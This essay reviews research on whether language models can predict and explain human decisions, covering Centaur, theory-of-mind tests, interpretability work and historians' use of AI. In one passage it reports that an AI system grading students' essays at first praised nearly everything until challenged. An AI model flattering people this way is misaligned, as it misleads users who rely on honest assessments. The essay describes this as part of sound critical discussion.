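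In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose a particular option every time. A participant who understood the instruction would follow it, but Centaur often kept giving the answers that people had given in the original task. It had apparently learned to continue a sequence of choices without relying much on what the choices were about. Another critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), argues that nobody can interpret such a model's performance without examining its training data closely.

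A third group, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), had Centaur produce whole sessions in place of a human participant. In the main test by Binz and colleagues, the model always saw what a real person had done so far and predicted only the next step. Without that record, its errors can accumulate. Their paper, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reports that Centaur's behaviour then differs systematically from people's, even though its step-by-step predictions are strong.

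Binz and colleagues had themselves called this a much stronger test, and they reported that Centaur passed it in three kinds of experiment. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. Defenders can fairly say that Centaur may still be a good forecasting tool for the experiments it was built for, even if it is wrong about digit spans of 256. But this doesn't help much to explain why people choose as they do, because an explanation should also hold when somebody changes the instructions.

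### Adding a theory of choice

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), Ori Plonsky and his colleagues combined a learning algorithm with BEAST, a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles. According to BEAST, people are sensitive to each option's average payoff, but they also imagine possible outcomes in several biased ways. They may treat all outcomes as equally likely, dwell on the worst one, or care only whether they win or lose.

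Suppose someone can have 3 dollars for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4 dollars. The gamble is worth 3.20 dollars on average, so it looks better. If she treats its two outcomes, 4 and 0, as equally likely, it looks worth only 2. If she dwells on the worst outcome, it looks worth nothing. BEAST therefore predicts that many people will take the 3 dollars. The combined model gives the algorithm the theory's predictions and the quantities used to calculate them, and the algorithm learns from data where the predictions are wrong and corrects them.

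The combination won a competition for predicting choices between gambles. On larger data sets, it was more accurate than both dozens of purely psychological models and neural networks trained on large amounts of data. It also generalized well to new experimental settings.

This result is evidence that theories of behaviour remain useful even when data are plentiful, because ideas about what moves people contained information that the networks had not extracted from a very large number of choices. But the result concerns averages. BEAST describes tendencies that influence many people, most of whom would probably not mention them as reasons for their choices. If a woman takes the 3 dollars because that is exactly her bus fare, the data record only a safe choice, and the model correctly predicts it from tendencies that were not her reason.

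### Similar choices from different processes

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models from 2024 and early 2025 with 360 people on three standard psychological tests. In one of these, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks without being told how they differ. Two decks pay well each time but lose money in the long run because of occasional penalties. The other two pay less each time but are better overall.

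All five models did better than the people. By the last ten rounds, the models and the people were both drawing mostly from the two good decks, so counting only good and bad draws would suggest that they had learned the same thing. But the people divided their draws about evenly between the good decks, while each model clearly preferred one of them. Some models favoured the deck with rare, large penalties and others the one with frequent, small penalties. Li and colleagues also fitted a standard learning model to the draws, and the results implied that the language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did and stuck more rigidly to whichever deck currently looked best.

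In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten red and blue boxes, guesses which colour hides a coin, and decides how many points to bet. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four, and bet more as the odds improved. Two of the models, OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet around 90 per cent of the maximum whatever the odds, and earned the most. If a correct guess wins as much as a wrong one loses, a player who cares only about the average result should bet heavily even at six to four. People evidently also cared about something else, such as not losing most of their points on a single guess.

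Li and colleagues inferred the difference in learning from choices, without looking inside either kind of player. Strictly, then, they found only that the patterns of choice differ when examined closely enough. Newer language models may also behave differently from those they tested. Still, their study is a good demonstration that players can succeed at a decision task, and even agree about which options are good, while reaching their decisions in quite different ways. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make the same point about people in *Position*. Two negotiators may get the same discount for a client, one by listening for shared values and the other by making threats.

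A model's choices can closely match people's and still have a different origin. Prospect theory, developed by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people take more risks when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five language models invented scenarios in which all the options had the same average payoff. In a border dispute, the models followed the pattern the theory predicts for people, taking the riskier option in about 75 per cent of cases when the text emphasised losses and about 33 per cent when it emphasised gains.

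But when Payne gave two of the models similar problems as bare mathematics, the effect disappeared. It reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models played safe more often when the text was about losses. Payne concludes that the models picked up these tendencies from the language people use to write about war, sport and work. That seems plausible for the border dispute, but his most dramatic result is less convincing. The models nearly always gambled when their sports team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, and nearly always played safe when the score was level. However, a coach that far behind has a good reason to gamble, whatever the average payoffs.

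If Payne is right, a model and a general could make the same choice in the same crisis, but fear of losing territory would explain only the general's choice. The model's choice would result from how sentences about losing territory usually continue.

### What a successful forecast may have captured

A good reply to all this is that researchers found most of these differences by looking at more choices, or at the same ones in finer detail. A model with the wrong account of what drives people should therefore eventually make wrong predictions in some situation. If it kept predicting correctly in new situations, including some quite unlike its training data, it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in the model corresponded to what drives the choices. Centaur's success with magic carpets and logic problems is evidence of this kind. So is the finding that Centaur's uncertainty about a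 choice predicted how long people took to make it better than the uncertainty of Llama or the specialised models did.

The best evidence comes from a case study by Binz and colleagues. Participants had chosen between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them well. The researchers gave these records to a version of DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies psychologists had originally considered, but much worse than Centaur did (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

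The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert preferred it. So people weighed the number of ratings against the quality of the experts even when there was no tie. A revised formula with this change scored 71.7, as good as Centaur. Centaur had evidently captured something about what drove these choices, and the researchers were able to state it in words.

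Once the one-line formula came to predict the choices as well as the 70-billion-parameter network, accuracy could not show which was closer to how the participants actually decided. Asking the participants would have helped, since Morris and colleagues found that people who choose from a table of attributes can often report quite accurately how much weight they gave each one.

The other limit is that new cases may not differ in the way needed to test whether a model captures someone's reasons. The program that predicted a Supreme Court justice's vote from those of her eight colleagues would probably keep working in hundreds of new cases, even on subjects the court had never considered, because all nine justices would hear the same arguments. It would still contain nothing about why she votes as she does. This is the identifiability problem again, since showing what the program lacks would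 require giving her a different case file from her colleagues, which never happens in ordinary court business.

The reply is therefore right that accurate prediction across very different situations is evidence that a model has captured some cause of people's choices. It is much weaker evidence about anyone's motivating reason. Psych-101 is very large, but it records only outcomes. Centaur was built on Llama, which had also been trained on text in which people give their reasons.

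## Language models trained on people's stated reasons, 2020–2026

Much of the text used to train language models gives people's reasons alongside their decisions, so the claim that training data lacks reasons is false as a general claim about these models. The text also contains disputes over those reasons. A model trained on a large share of what people have published about the Cuban missile crisis has processed Sorensen's 1965 account, transcripts of Kennedy's tapes, and articles about what Sorensen admitted in 1989.

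Such a model can learn from the later sources that the aides concealed the assurance about Turkey, and perhaps that aides often protect their president. But next-word training rewards the model for predicting whichever version a text contains, and nothing in the procedure marks which version is true.

### What the text leaves out

Many of the reasons behind people's decisions are never written down. In *AI and the Historian*, Adamantidi (2026) interviewed John Lewis Gaddis, a Cold War historian at Yale, and told him that ChatGPT had summed him up by his Pulitzer Prize, his post and his field. Gaddis replied with some of the reasons behind his career, which he said were not on Wikipedia. He became a historian because a professor called him in, praised a paper of his and suggested the career. He moved to Yale because his first marriage was ending and he did not want to be lonely in a small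 town.

The interview is now online, so future models can learn these reasons. Most people never give an interview about why they moved or changed jobs. Gaddis was also speaking decades after the events, and such late reports are less reliable.

According to an article reposted by beSpacific, the historian Lara Putnam warned that digitised sources favour English, wealthy countries and official printed documents. A model's training data therefore probably contains more about a ministry's stated reasons for raising a tax than about a village's reasons for refusing to pay it.

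Other reasons are missing because nobody could write them down. An experienced loan officer may notice something evasive in the way an applicant talks about her suppliers without being able to say what it is. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A trainee can pick some of it up by sitting in on the interviews, which a model trained on the bank's letters cannot do. The claim about data still has some force here, although recordings of the interviews would weaken it.

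### Bender and Koller's octopus

A more basic objection is that a model cannot learn what any of this text means, however many reasons it contains. The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued this about systems trained only to predict text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

They distinguished form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation

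M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i. Listeners do this by combining the conventional meaning of the words with what they know about the situation and the speaker. If the loan officer writes "insufficient collateral", the conventional meaning concerns the baker's assets, but his intent may be to end the correspondence. On this definition, understanding a sentence already involves some grasp of why a person said it.

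In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's reply to almost anything A says. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

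The octopus can manage small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. A then sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, but B often answered similar messages with praise, so the octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this because she assumes that a person meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

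The argument has three steps: meaning connects language with something outside it, a system trained only on text receives nothing from outside, and no amount of text contains enough information to reconstruct the connection. Bender and Koller supported the last step, which is the disputed one, by comparing such a system to a model trained on all the Java code on a large public website but never shown what any program does when it runs. They wrote that asking this model to run a program would be unfair because its training data lack what it would need.

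Searle had assumed that the answers from his Chinese room would be perfect. Bender and Koller instead predicted that a system trained only on text would eventually give answers that revealed its lack of understanding. They asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, what someone with only some sticks should do about a bear, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Current models give sensible advice about bears, but this does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because they exempted systems trained on more than form. They accepted that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, from pairs of passages that people had labelled by how they are related, or even from Java code that includes tests of what a program should output. Developers now train models on images, people's ratings of answers, and programming tasks checked by running the code, so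 the argument may not apply to these models.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument is less convincing about the limits of text itself. The octopus in their thought experiment overhears two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from manuals, encyclopedias and first-hand accounts of events such as bear encounters. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That follows only if the octopus cannot generalise from the messages it has seen, and language models plainly can to some extent. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of their improvement came from more text and how much from other kinds of training.

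### Meaning from relations and from other speakers

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although nobody has ever seen one. Somebody who understands "collateral" knows that a borrower pledges it, a lender can seize it after a default, and more of it makes a loan safer. Text contains a lot of information about such relations, so if a model's internal states relate to one another in similar ways, the model has captured part of the meaning.

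This reply works better for reasons than for coconuts. Understanding that the baker's debts count against the loan mostly means understanding how debts, income and missed payments are related, while recognising a coconut takes some contact with coconuts, or at least with pictures of them.

Bender and Koller illustrated a remaining difficulty with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Somebody who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. Similarly, a network of relations might fit the world in several ways, or might not be about the world at all. A more detailed network can fit in fewer ways, but nobody has shown that only the right one would be left.

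Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a different reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They drew on philosophers such as Saul Kripke, who held that a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, because she learned the name from others, who learned it from people who knew him. Models likewise learn from text by people who handled coconuts and refused loans, and Mandelkern and Linzen argued that this may be enough for a model's words to refer to coconuts and loans.

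If they are right, the model's sentence can be about the loan officer even though the model has never met him. But referring to something requires very little understanding of it. Kripke's speaker can refer to Feynman without being able to explain any of Feynman's decisions. Whether a model can do more than refer to people's states of mind is partly an experimental question.

### False-belief tests, 2023–2024

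Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Their best-known test of this ability involves false beliefs. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label. A child who understands that beliefs can be wrong will say that Sam expects chocolate.

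Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in early 2023 that recent language models could solve false-belief tasks. In the version he published in 2024, he tested eleven models on 40 new tasks. Each task consisted of a story in which a character holds a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The oldest models solved none, two GPT-3.5 models solved 20 per cent, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies.

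Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, showed that a GPT-3.5 model could easily fail. When he made the mislabelled bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. It made similar mistakes when Sam could not read the label. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, because someone who understood why Sam was mistaken in the original version would see that a transparent bag changes the answer.

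James Strachan and his colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in 2024, using tests of false belief, irony, hints, misleading statements and social blunders. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of the tests but did badly on social blunders, such as insulting a pair of curtains in front of the person who has just bought them. When asked whether the speaker knew who had bought the curtains, GPT-4 tended to answer that it could not tell from the story. It usually answered correctly when the researchers asked which was more likely, so it had apparently made the inference but not given it as a definite answer.

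### Stating a belief and using it

To explain what a person does by what she believes, one has to see how the belief would lead her to act. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test whether language models can do this. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary was likely to be aware of the mould and whether she would pay for the chips or report them. After being told that she had paid, they had to say whether that was reasonable.

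Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all considered valid. The stories avoid words such as "notice" and "believe", which might reveal to a model that a character's knowledge matters. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models.

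| Model | Awareness | Next action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o scored 15 per cent on a question with two answers, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It consistently treated Mary as unreasonable for buying chips that only the reader knew were mouldy. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it wrote a plausible argument about the dangers of snakes and reached the same wrong answer.

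Some of the low scores for judgment may come from the wording, since "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Was it a good idea to buy mouldy chips?" However, when the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, its score rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent for judgment and from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for the next action, so it could use the information if something drew attention to it. GPT-4o improved too, but only to 42.2 per cent on judgment.

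Judged by Hills's list of abilities, many of these models could state the key fact but were poor at working out what followed from it. Such a model might correctly report that the loan officer never opened the appendix with the school contract, then explain his refusal as if he had read it.

### Harder tests in 2026

Newer tests often nest one belief inside another. Suppose Amy and Ben are together when they see a cake go into a cupboard. Ben leaves, and Amy moves the cake to the fridge. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is a second-order question, and the answer is the cupboard. Adding another person's belief to the chain makes the question third-order, and so on.

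At Tsinghua University, You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, found that many long questions are easier than they look. If four people all watch the cake's last move together, a fourth-order question about them has the same answer as the question of where the cake is. The researchers therefore shortened each question one name at a time and identified the latest event that settled each shortened version. If the events for the k versions are s₁, …, sₖ, the question's effective order is the number of different events among them:

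r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}| ≤ k.

In the cupboard example, Amy's belief about where the cake is depends on the move to the fridge, while her belief about where Ben thinks it is depends on the earlier event, so r = 2. When everyone watches the same final move, r = 1 however many names the question contains. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only three of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. High scores on such tests may be weak evidence of how well a model distinguishes several people's beliefs.

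The researchers wrote their own test, HopToM, with 1,000 questions whose effective order equals the number of names. When they had to answer directly, four recent models averaged 73.5 per cent correct on first-order questions, 44.6 per cent on second-order questions and 20.0 per cent on fourth-order questions. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0 per cent at first order to 32.5 per cent at fourth, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.5 to 16.0 per cent.

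These figures understate what the models can do. With extended reasoning switched on, the models averaged 60.5 per cent on fourth-order questions and 57.9 per cent on fifth-order questions. In a small pilot study, people who could not reread the stories while answering got 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions right, so comparing their score with the models' is unfair to them.

The researchers then had a model read each story once and list who had learned what, and who knew that they had learned it. An ordinary computer program used the list to answer the questions. When the model used extended reasoning, this method raised the average to 83.2 per cent at fourth order and 85.8 at fifth. When the researchers supplied correct lists for 90 of the questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining errors on those questions came from the model's lists.

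Explaining a decision often takes two or three layers of belief, but rarely four. Kennedy's worry about Berlin depended on how he expected Khrushchev to interpret an attack on Cuba. A model that confuses what Kennedy believed with what Khrushchev believed will get such a reason wrong. Even a perfect score on HopToM would not settle whether a model can grasp the reasons behind decisions, because the test concerns where people think things are, and its stories state who saw what. No character in them has several motives for the same action, as Kennedy did.

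### Tracing beliefs inside a model

A model could answer correctly about Sam or Amy by following a systematic procedure, or because the story superficially resembles familiar ones. To find out which, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues changed the internal states of three open models, mainly the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, while the models were answering (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025).

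The stories all have the same form. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The correct answer is "coffee" when the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is asked what Bob believes the cup contains.

The researchers proposed that the model gives each character, object and drink an internal label for whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the labels for Carla and the cup with the label for coffee. When asked the question, the model uses "Carla" and "cup" to look up the label "second drink", then uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each step a lookback.

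A language model processes text in a series of layers. To test whether the middle layers contain only a label for the answer, the researchers copied the model's internal states from a second story into the original one. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea" and its label is "first drink". If the middle layers contain only that label, the copied state should make the model look for the first drink in the original story, which is beer. The model did answer "beer" when the state came from layers 34 to 52, even though "beer" is not the correct answer for either story. When the state came from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then it had already retrieved the word.

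This is strong evidence that the labels help cause the answer. Finding only a pattern in the network that correlates with "second drink" would not rule out that the pattern has no effect on the answer. The experiment is also evidence against the model merely associating Carla with coffee, since that association would not explain why it answers "beer". At least for these stories, the model does not work like Block's gigantic table of replies.

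It is less clear that the mechanism has much to do with belief, because the same labels could track which drawer contains which tool. The part most specific to belief appears in stories that state that Bob can observe Carla. The model then forms another internal label for who can see whom and uses it to treat Bob as having seen what Carla did. When the researchers copied the internal states for "can observe" into a story where Bob could not see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

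The researchers studied only very simple cases that the model answered correctly. They warn against treating the results as evidence of consciousness. The results also do not show how a model represents motives, because nobody in the stories has a reason for choosing beer over coffee.

You and colleagues also examined wrong answers, using two other open models. When the answer was correct, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer more than 100,000 times less probable. Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. For example, a model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is might say where Amy thinks it is. In 81 per cent of these cases for one model and 90 per cent for the other, the paragraph that most affected the answer was the one that settled the shorter question. The models had used evidence from the story that applied to the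 wrong person's point of view.

### Expecting people to be more rational than they are

More generally, language models overestimate how rationally people make decisions. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large set of real human choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff more often than they actually did.

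When people interpret someone else's choice, they tend to assume, mistakenly, that the person chose sensibly. The language models' interpretations closely matched theirs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reflect how people expect others to act rather than how people actually act.

The mistake may come from training on stated reasons, though the experiment did not test its cause. People who explain a decision in writing usually give reasons that support it and leave out causes such as tiredness, so a model trained on these explanations may tend to attribute every refusal to a respectable reason.

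The finding also makes agreement with human judges a poor test of accuracy. If a manager and a model both conclude that the officer must have been worried about the debts, they may share an assumption about loan officers that is wrong in this case.

Liu and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the newer evidence is mostly about what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models with extended reasoning maximise expected gains unless their instructions suggest otherwise. In economic experiments, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger or more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but that the most advanced models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. Neither study shows whether the problem has gone away, because a model could choose rationally and still correctly predict other people's mistakes.

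A language model trained on people's stated reasons may still be able to grasp the reasons behind their decisions, because its training text also includes decades of research on how people misjudge risks. Current models can describe that research in detail, but they may not apply it. The models tested in SimpleToM could also state what mattered, then failed to use it.

### Historians' use of language models

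Historians have more practice than most people with records that omit or misstate reasons. Gaddis told Adamantidi that language models are "immensely useful" for finding patterns in large bodies of material. He also uses them to find passages he remembers, such as the one in *War and Peace* where Prince Andrei passes an oak that looks dead and later finds it in leaf. He calls this faster note-taking and says it doesn't replace reading the book, since a reader needs a reason to ask about the oak.

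He worries less about invented facts than many of his colleagues do. Some historians have always manipulated evidence, started from a fixed point of view or been incompetent, he said, and the profession deals with them by arguing over each new book. He does not think AI is different in kind. The comparison is fair up to a point, but reviewers have months to examine a book, while a model can produce a new account of the blockade every few seconds.

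In one of Gaddis's classes, students wrote a short autobiographical essay, had an AI system grade it and then graded its assessment. At first the system praised nearly everything, but its comments became tougher and more useful when students challenged it. Gaddis wanted them to learn to ask, "How do you know that?"

He also thinks AI could help leaders notice dangers they have overlooked. His example is the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities. He believes nobody had properly considered how Iran could respond in the Strait of Hormuz. This use concerns normative reasons, which a system could list without finding out why a president ordered the attack.

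Other historians are more sceptical. A committee report published by the Simpson Center (2026) calls it a "category error" to think that a language model could do historical work. The committee argues that historians create new frameworks for understanding the past, while AI fits data into existing ones, and that no amount of refinement will change this. The report is right that a model trained on earlier histories will tend to repeat their categories. But it presents this as a limit in principle, and the passage gives no test for whether a framework is new.

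The American Historical Association makes a more specific criticism, that AI tools turn an unfamiliar past into categories familiar today. This is a serious problem for explaining decisions, because a model that interprets actions by modern standards of good sense could easily attribute a modern motive to a medieval king. Dray's method was meant to prevent this by making historians look for evidence of the agent's own unusual beliefs and principles. A model can also do this if someone gives it the documents and asks it to.

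Models have become much better at finding documents. Blevins recalls in *Generative AI and History in 2025* that at the end of 2024 they often supplied links to sources that did not exist. A year later, he asked ChatGPT for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the American West, his own field, and it returned a 7,000-word report after six minutes of online research.

A student can check a model's answer to Gaddis's question if it comes with real sources. If the answer is that Kennedy chose the blockade because of Berlin, and it cites the recording of 19 October, she can read the transcript and confirm that he gave the military chiefs this reason. She will also see that he was trying to persuade them, which the model's answer may not include.

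## Telling an explanation of a decision from a plausible story, 2025–2026

A language model can cite the transcript of 19 October without showing that the danger to Berlin influenced Kennedy's decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have mostly tested such models on easier tasks than explaining decisions, and have too often treated success at those tasks as explanation. This position paper reports no experiment, but it sets out what one would have to show.

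### Predicting, narrating and explaining

Wang separates three claims about a model. A model predicts decisions if it captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on new choices is direct evidence of this. It generates rationales if its accounts of choices are coherent and plausible, which experts can judge by reading them. It explains decisions only if there is good evidence that its accounts track whatever produced, limited or shaped those decisions.

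A system can correctly predict a decision and give a plausible reason for it without explaining it. Suppose one program forecasts from the baker's file that the bank will refuse her, and a second program takes that forecast and writes that she offered too little collateral. If the bank does refuse her, but because the officer was worried about August, the forecast is right and the reason is wrong. Neither the accuracy of the forecast nor the quality of the writing would reveal the mistake.

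Wang also counts suggesting a testable mechanism as an intermediate achievement. Hempel had said much the same about historians who imagine themselves in a ruler's place.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models both to predict the decisions of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, and to give reasons for them. The models played the committee's members, reading economic data and reports, debating the options and voting. Their accuracy for meetings in 2023 and 2024 was 93.75 per cent, which corresponds to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Assuming that the committee would repeat its last move (up, down or no change) would have been right 12 times. Hou and colleagues also report that the models' reasoning matched the committee's communications. This is evidence that the models argue in the way the committee explains itself in public,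 but the members may have voted as they did for other reasons.

### Training a model to reason about gambles

Wang considers written reasoning that helps a model predict human decisions the strongest evidence short of explanation. The main example is *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which used a fairly small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and a large collection of human choices between pairs of gambles. In one pair, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B pays $25 with 90 per cent probability and $92 otherwise. About 71 per cent of people chose B.

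The researchers trained the model on 13,102 such problems. For each one, the model wrote 12 answers, each with step-by-step reasoning followed by a prediction of how many people would choose each option. An answer earned the reward

R = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|,

plus up to 0.5 for following the required format. For the pair above, a prediction of 60 per cent would earn 0.89. The training procedure then made answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Nobody told the model which reasoning was correct, so its reasoning affected the main reward only through the prediction at the end.

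On 1,462 new problems, the model's mean squared error fell from 0.0694 before training to 0.0148 after. Its predictions had been off by about 26 percentage points and were now off by about 12. Zhu and colleagues also trained two versions to give the percentages without any reasoning, and these did about equally well (0.0144 and 0.0155). The advantage of the reasoning was therefore that people could read it, since it made the predictions no more accurate than direct training did.

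To test whether the trained model relied on its reasoning, the researchers removed the final predictions and swapped the remaining text between the trained and untrained models. The trained model's reasoning reduced the untrained model's error to 0.0212, while the untrained model's reasoning raised the trained model's error to 0.0695. Most of the improvement evidently came from the text. However, a common step in the reasoning was to conclude what people would choose, so the text may still have strongly hinted at the answer.

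Twenty volunteers, mostly students and researchers in psychology and computer science, also compared the two models' reasoning without seeing the predictions. They judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5 per cent of trials, which in Wang's terms is evidence about rationales.

The most informative results come from artificial choices, because their cause was known. In one data set, the choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had. If A had one outcome and B had two, two thirds of the imaginary people chose A, whatever the amounts and probabilities. The model learned to predict these choices very well, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. Dislike of complexity rose from about 16th place to about 6th among the mechanisms in its reasoning.

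Zhu and colleagues correctly take this as evidence that the reasoning adapts to the data. But complexity was the only thing that influenced these choices, and the model still wrote more often about several mechanisms that had no influence. The researchers suspect the instructions caused this, since they were still about human choices. The model could predict the choices almost perfectly even though much of its reasoning was irrelevant to them.

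The reward makes this possible. Option B in the first example is worth 31.70 dollars on average, and a model that calculates this has a good reason to predict that most people will choose B. The calculation is useful even if most people never make it and just like the chance of winning 92 dollars. The data contain only the share of people who chose each option. Some of the 71 per cent may have calculated averages, and others may have thought that 25 dollars was close enough to 27 to take the chance. No single piece of reasoning could give everyone's motivating reason.

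A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that, after training that rewarded only results, a model's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning in 18 of 40 tasks.

### Wang's four requirements

Wang wants researchers to name the explanatory target, meaning what the model's account is supposed to be right about, before they credit a model with an explanation. The target might be how strongly people dislike losses, a rule such as comparing averages, the information people looked at, the order in which they considered it, an outside influence such as time pressure, or the mix of types of people in a group. If researchers don't name one, a model could mention loss aversion, attention and social norms, and its supporters could later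 claim credit for whichever fits the data.

Researchers also have to rule out weaker systems that could have produced the same result. Wang's list includes a program that only predicts, a predictor followed by a narrator, a model that writes reasons after learning the decision, a model that repeats textbook psychology, and a model trained to produce whatever judges find plausible. A study doesn't have to rule out all of these, but it must rule out the ones its design makes likely. If a narrator with the same predictions can write equally good reasons, the reasons are not evidence of explanation.

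The right test of an explanation depends on what it claims. To test the claim that people refuse a gamble because they dislike losses, an experimenter could give someone 10 dollars and then offer her a coin toss to win or lose 10 dollars. A second version could offer a choice between 10 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 20 dollars or nothing. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but only the first describes one of them as a loss. Somebody who merely dislikes risk should refuse the coin toss equally often in both, while somebody who dislikes losses should refuse it more often in the first. A claim about attention would need a different test, such as tracking eye movements.

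Wang also accepts carefully interpreted verbal reports as evidence. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such reports can add to data on choices. In the data it used, 72 people thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that might describe how that person chose, first from the choices alone and then from the choices and the spoken thoughts. Adding the spoken thoughts improved the programs' predictions for 59.7 per cent of people.

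For 69.4 per cent of people, the best program found using their spoken thoughts belonged to a different family from the best one found without them. Often the change was from programs that directly compare the values of two options to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because two searches through the same data can end in different places. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that it is often impossible to identify how someone made their choices from the choices alone, though it does not establish that the new programs are correct.

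Wang's last requirement is to limit the claim to what the test covered. If a model correctly identified the role of losses in one set of gambles, the claim would apply to those gambles and participants, but not to medical or moral decisions.

### Objections to Wang's standard

Some scientists think that accurate prediction is already the main achievement, even if nobody understands how the model does it. Wang does not object, as long as they call it prediction. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur, similarly argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

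Supporters of prediction have a better reply: Wang's tests are predictions too. Anyone who claims that people refuse the coin toss because they dislike losses is predicting that more people will accept it when nobody mentions a loss. The line between prediction and explanation is therefore less sharp than Wang's terms suggest. But, as with the Supreme Court forecasts, predicting more cases of the same kind may not show which of the rival reasons is correct, so Wang is right that ordinary accuracy is not enough.

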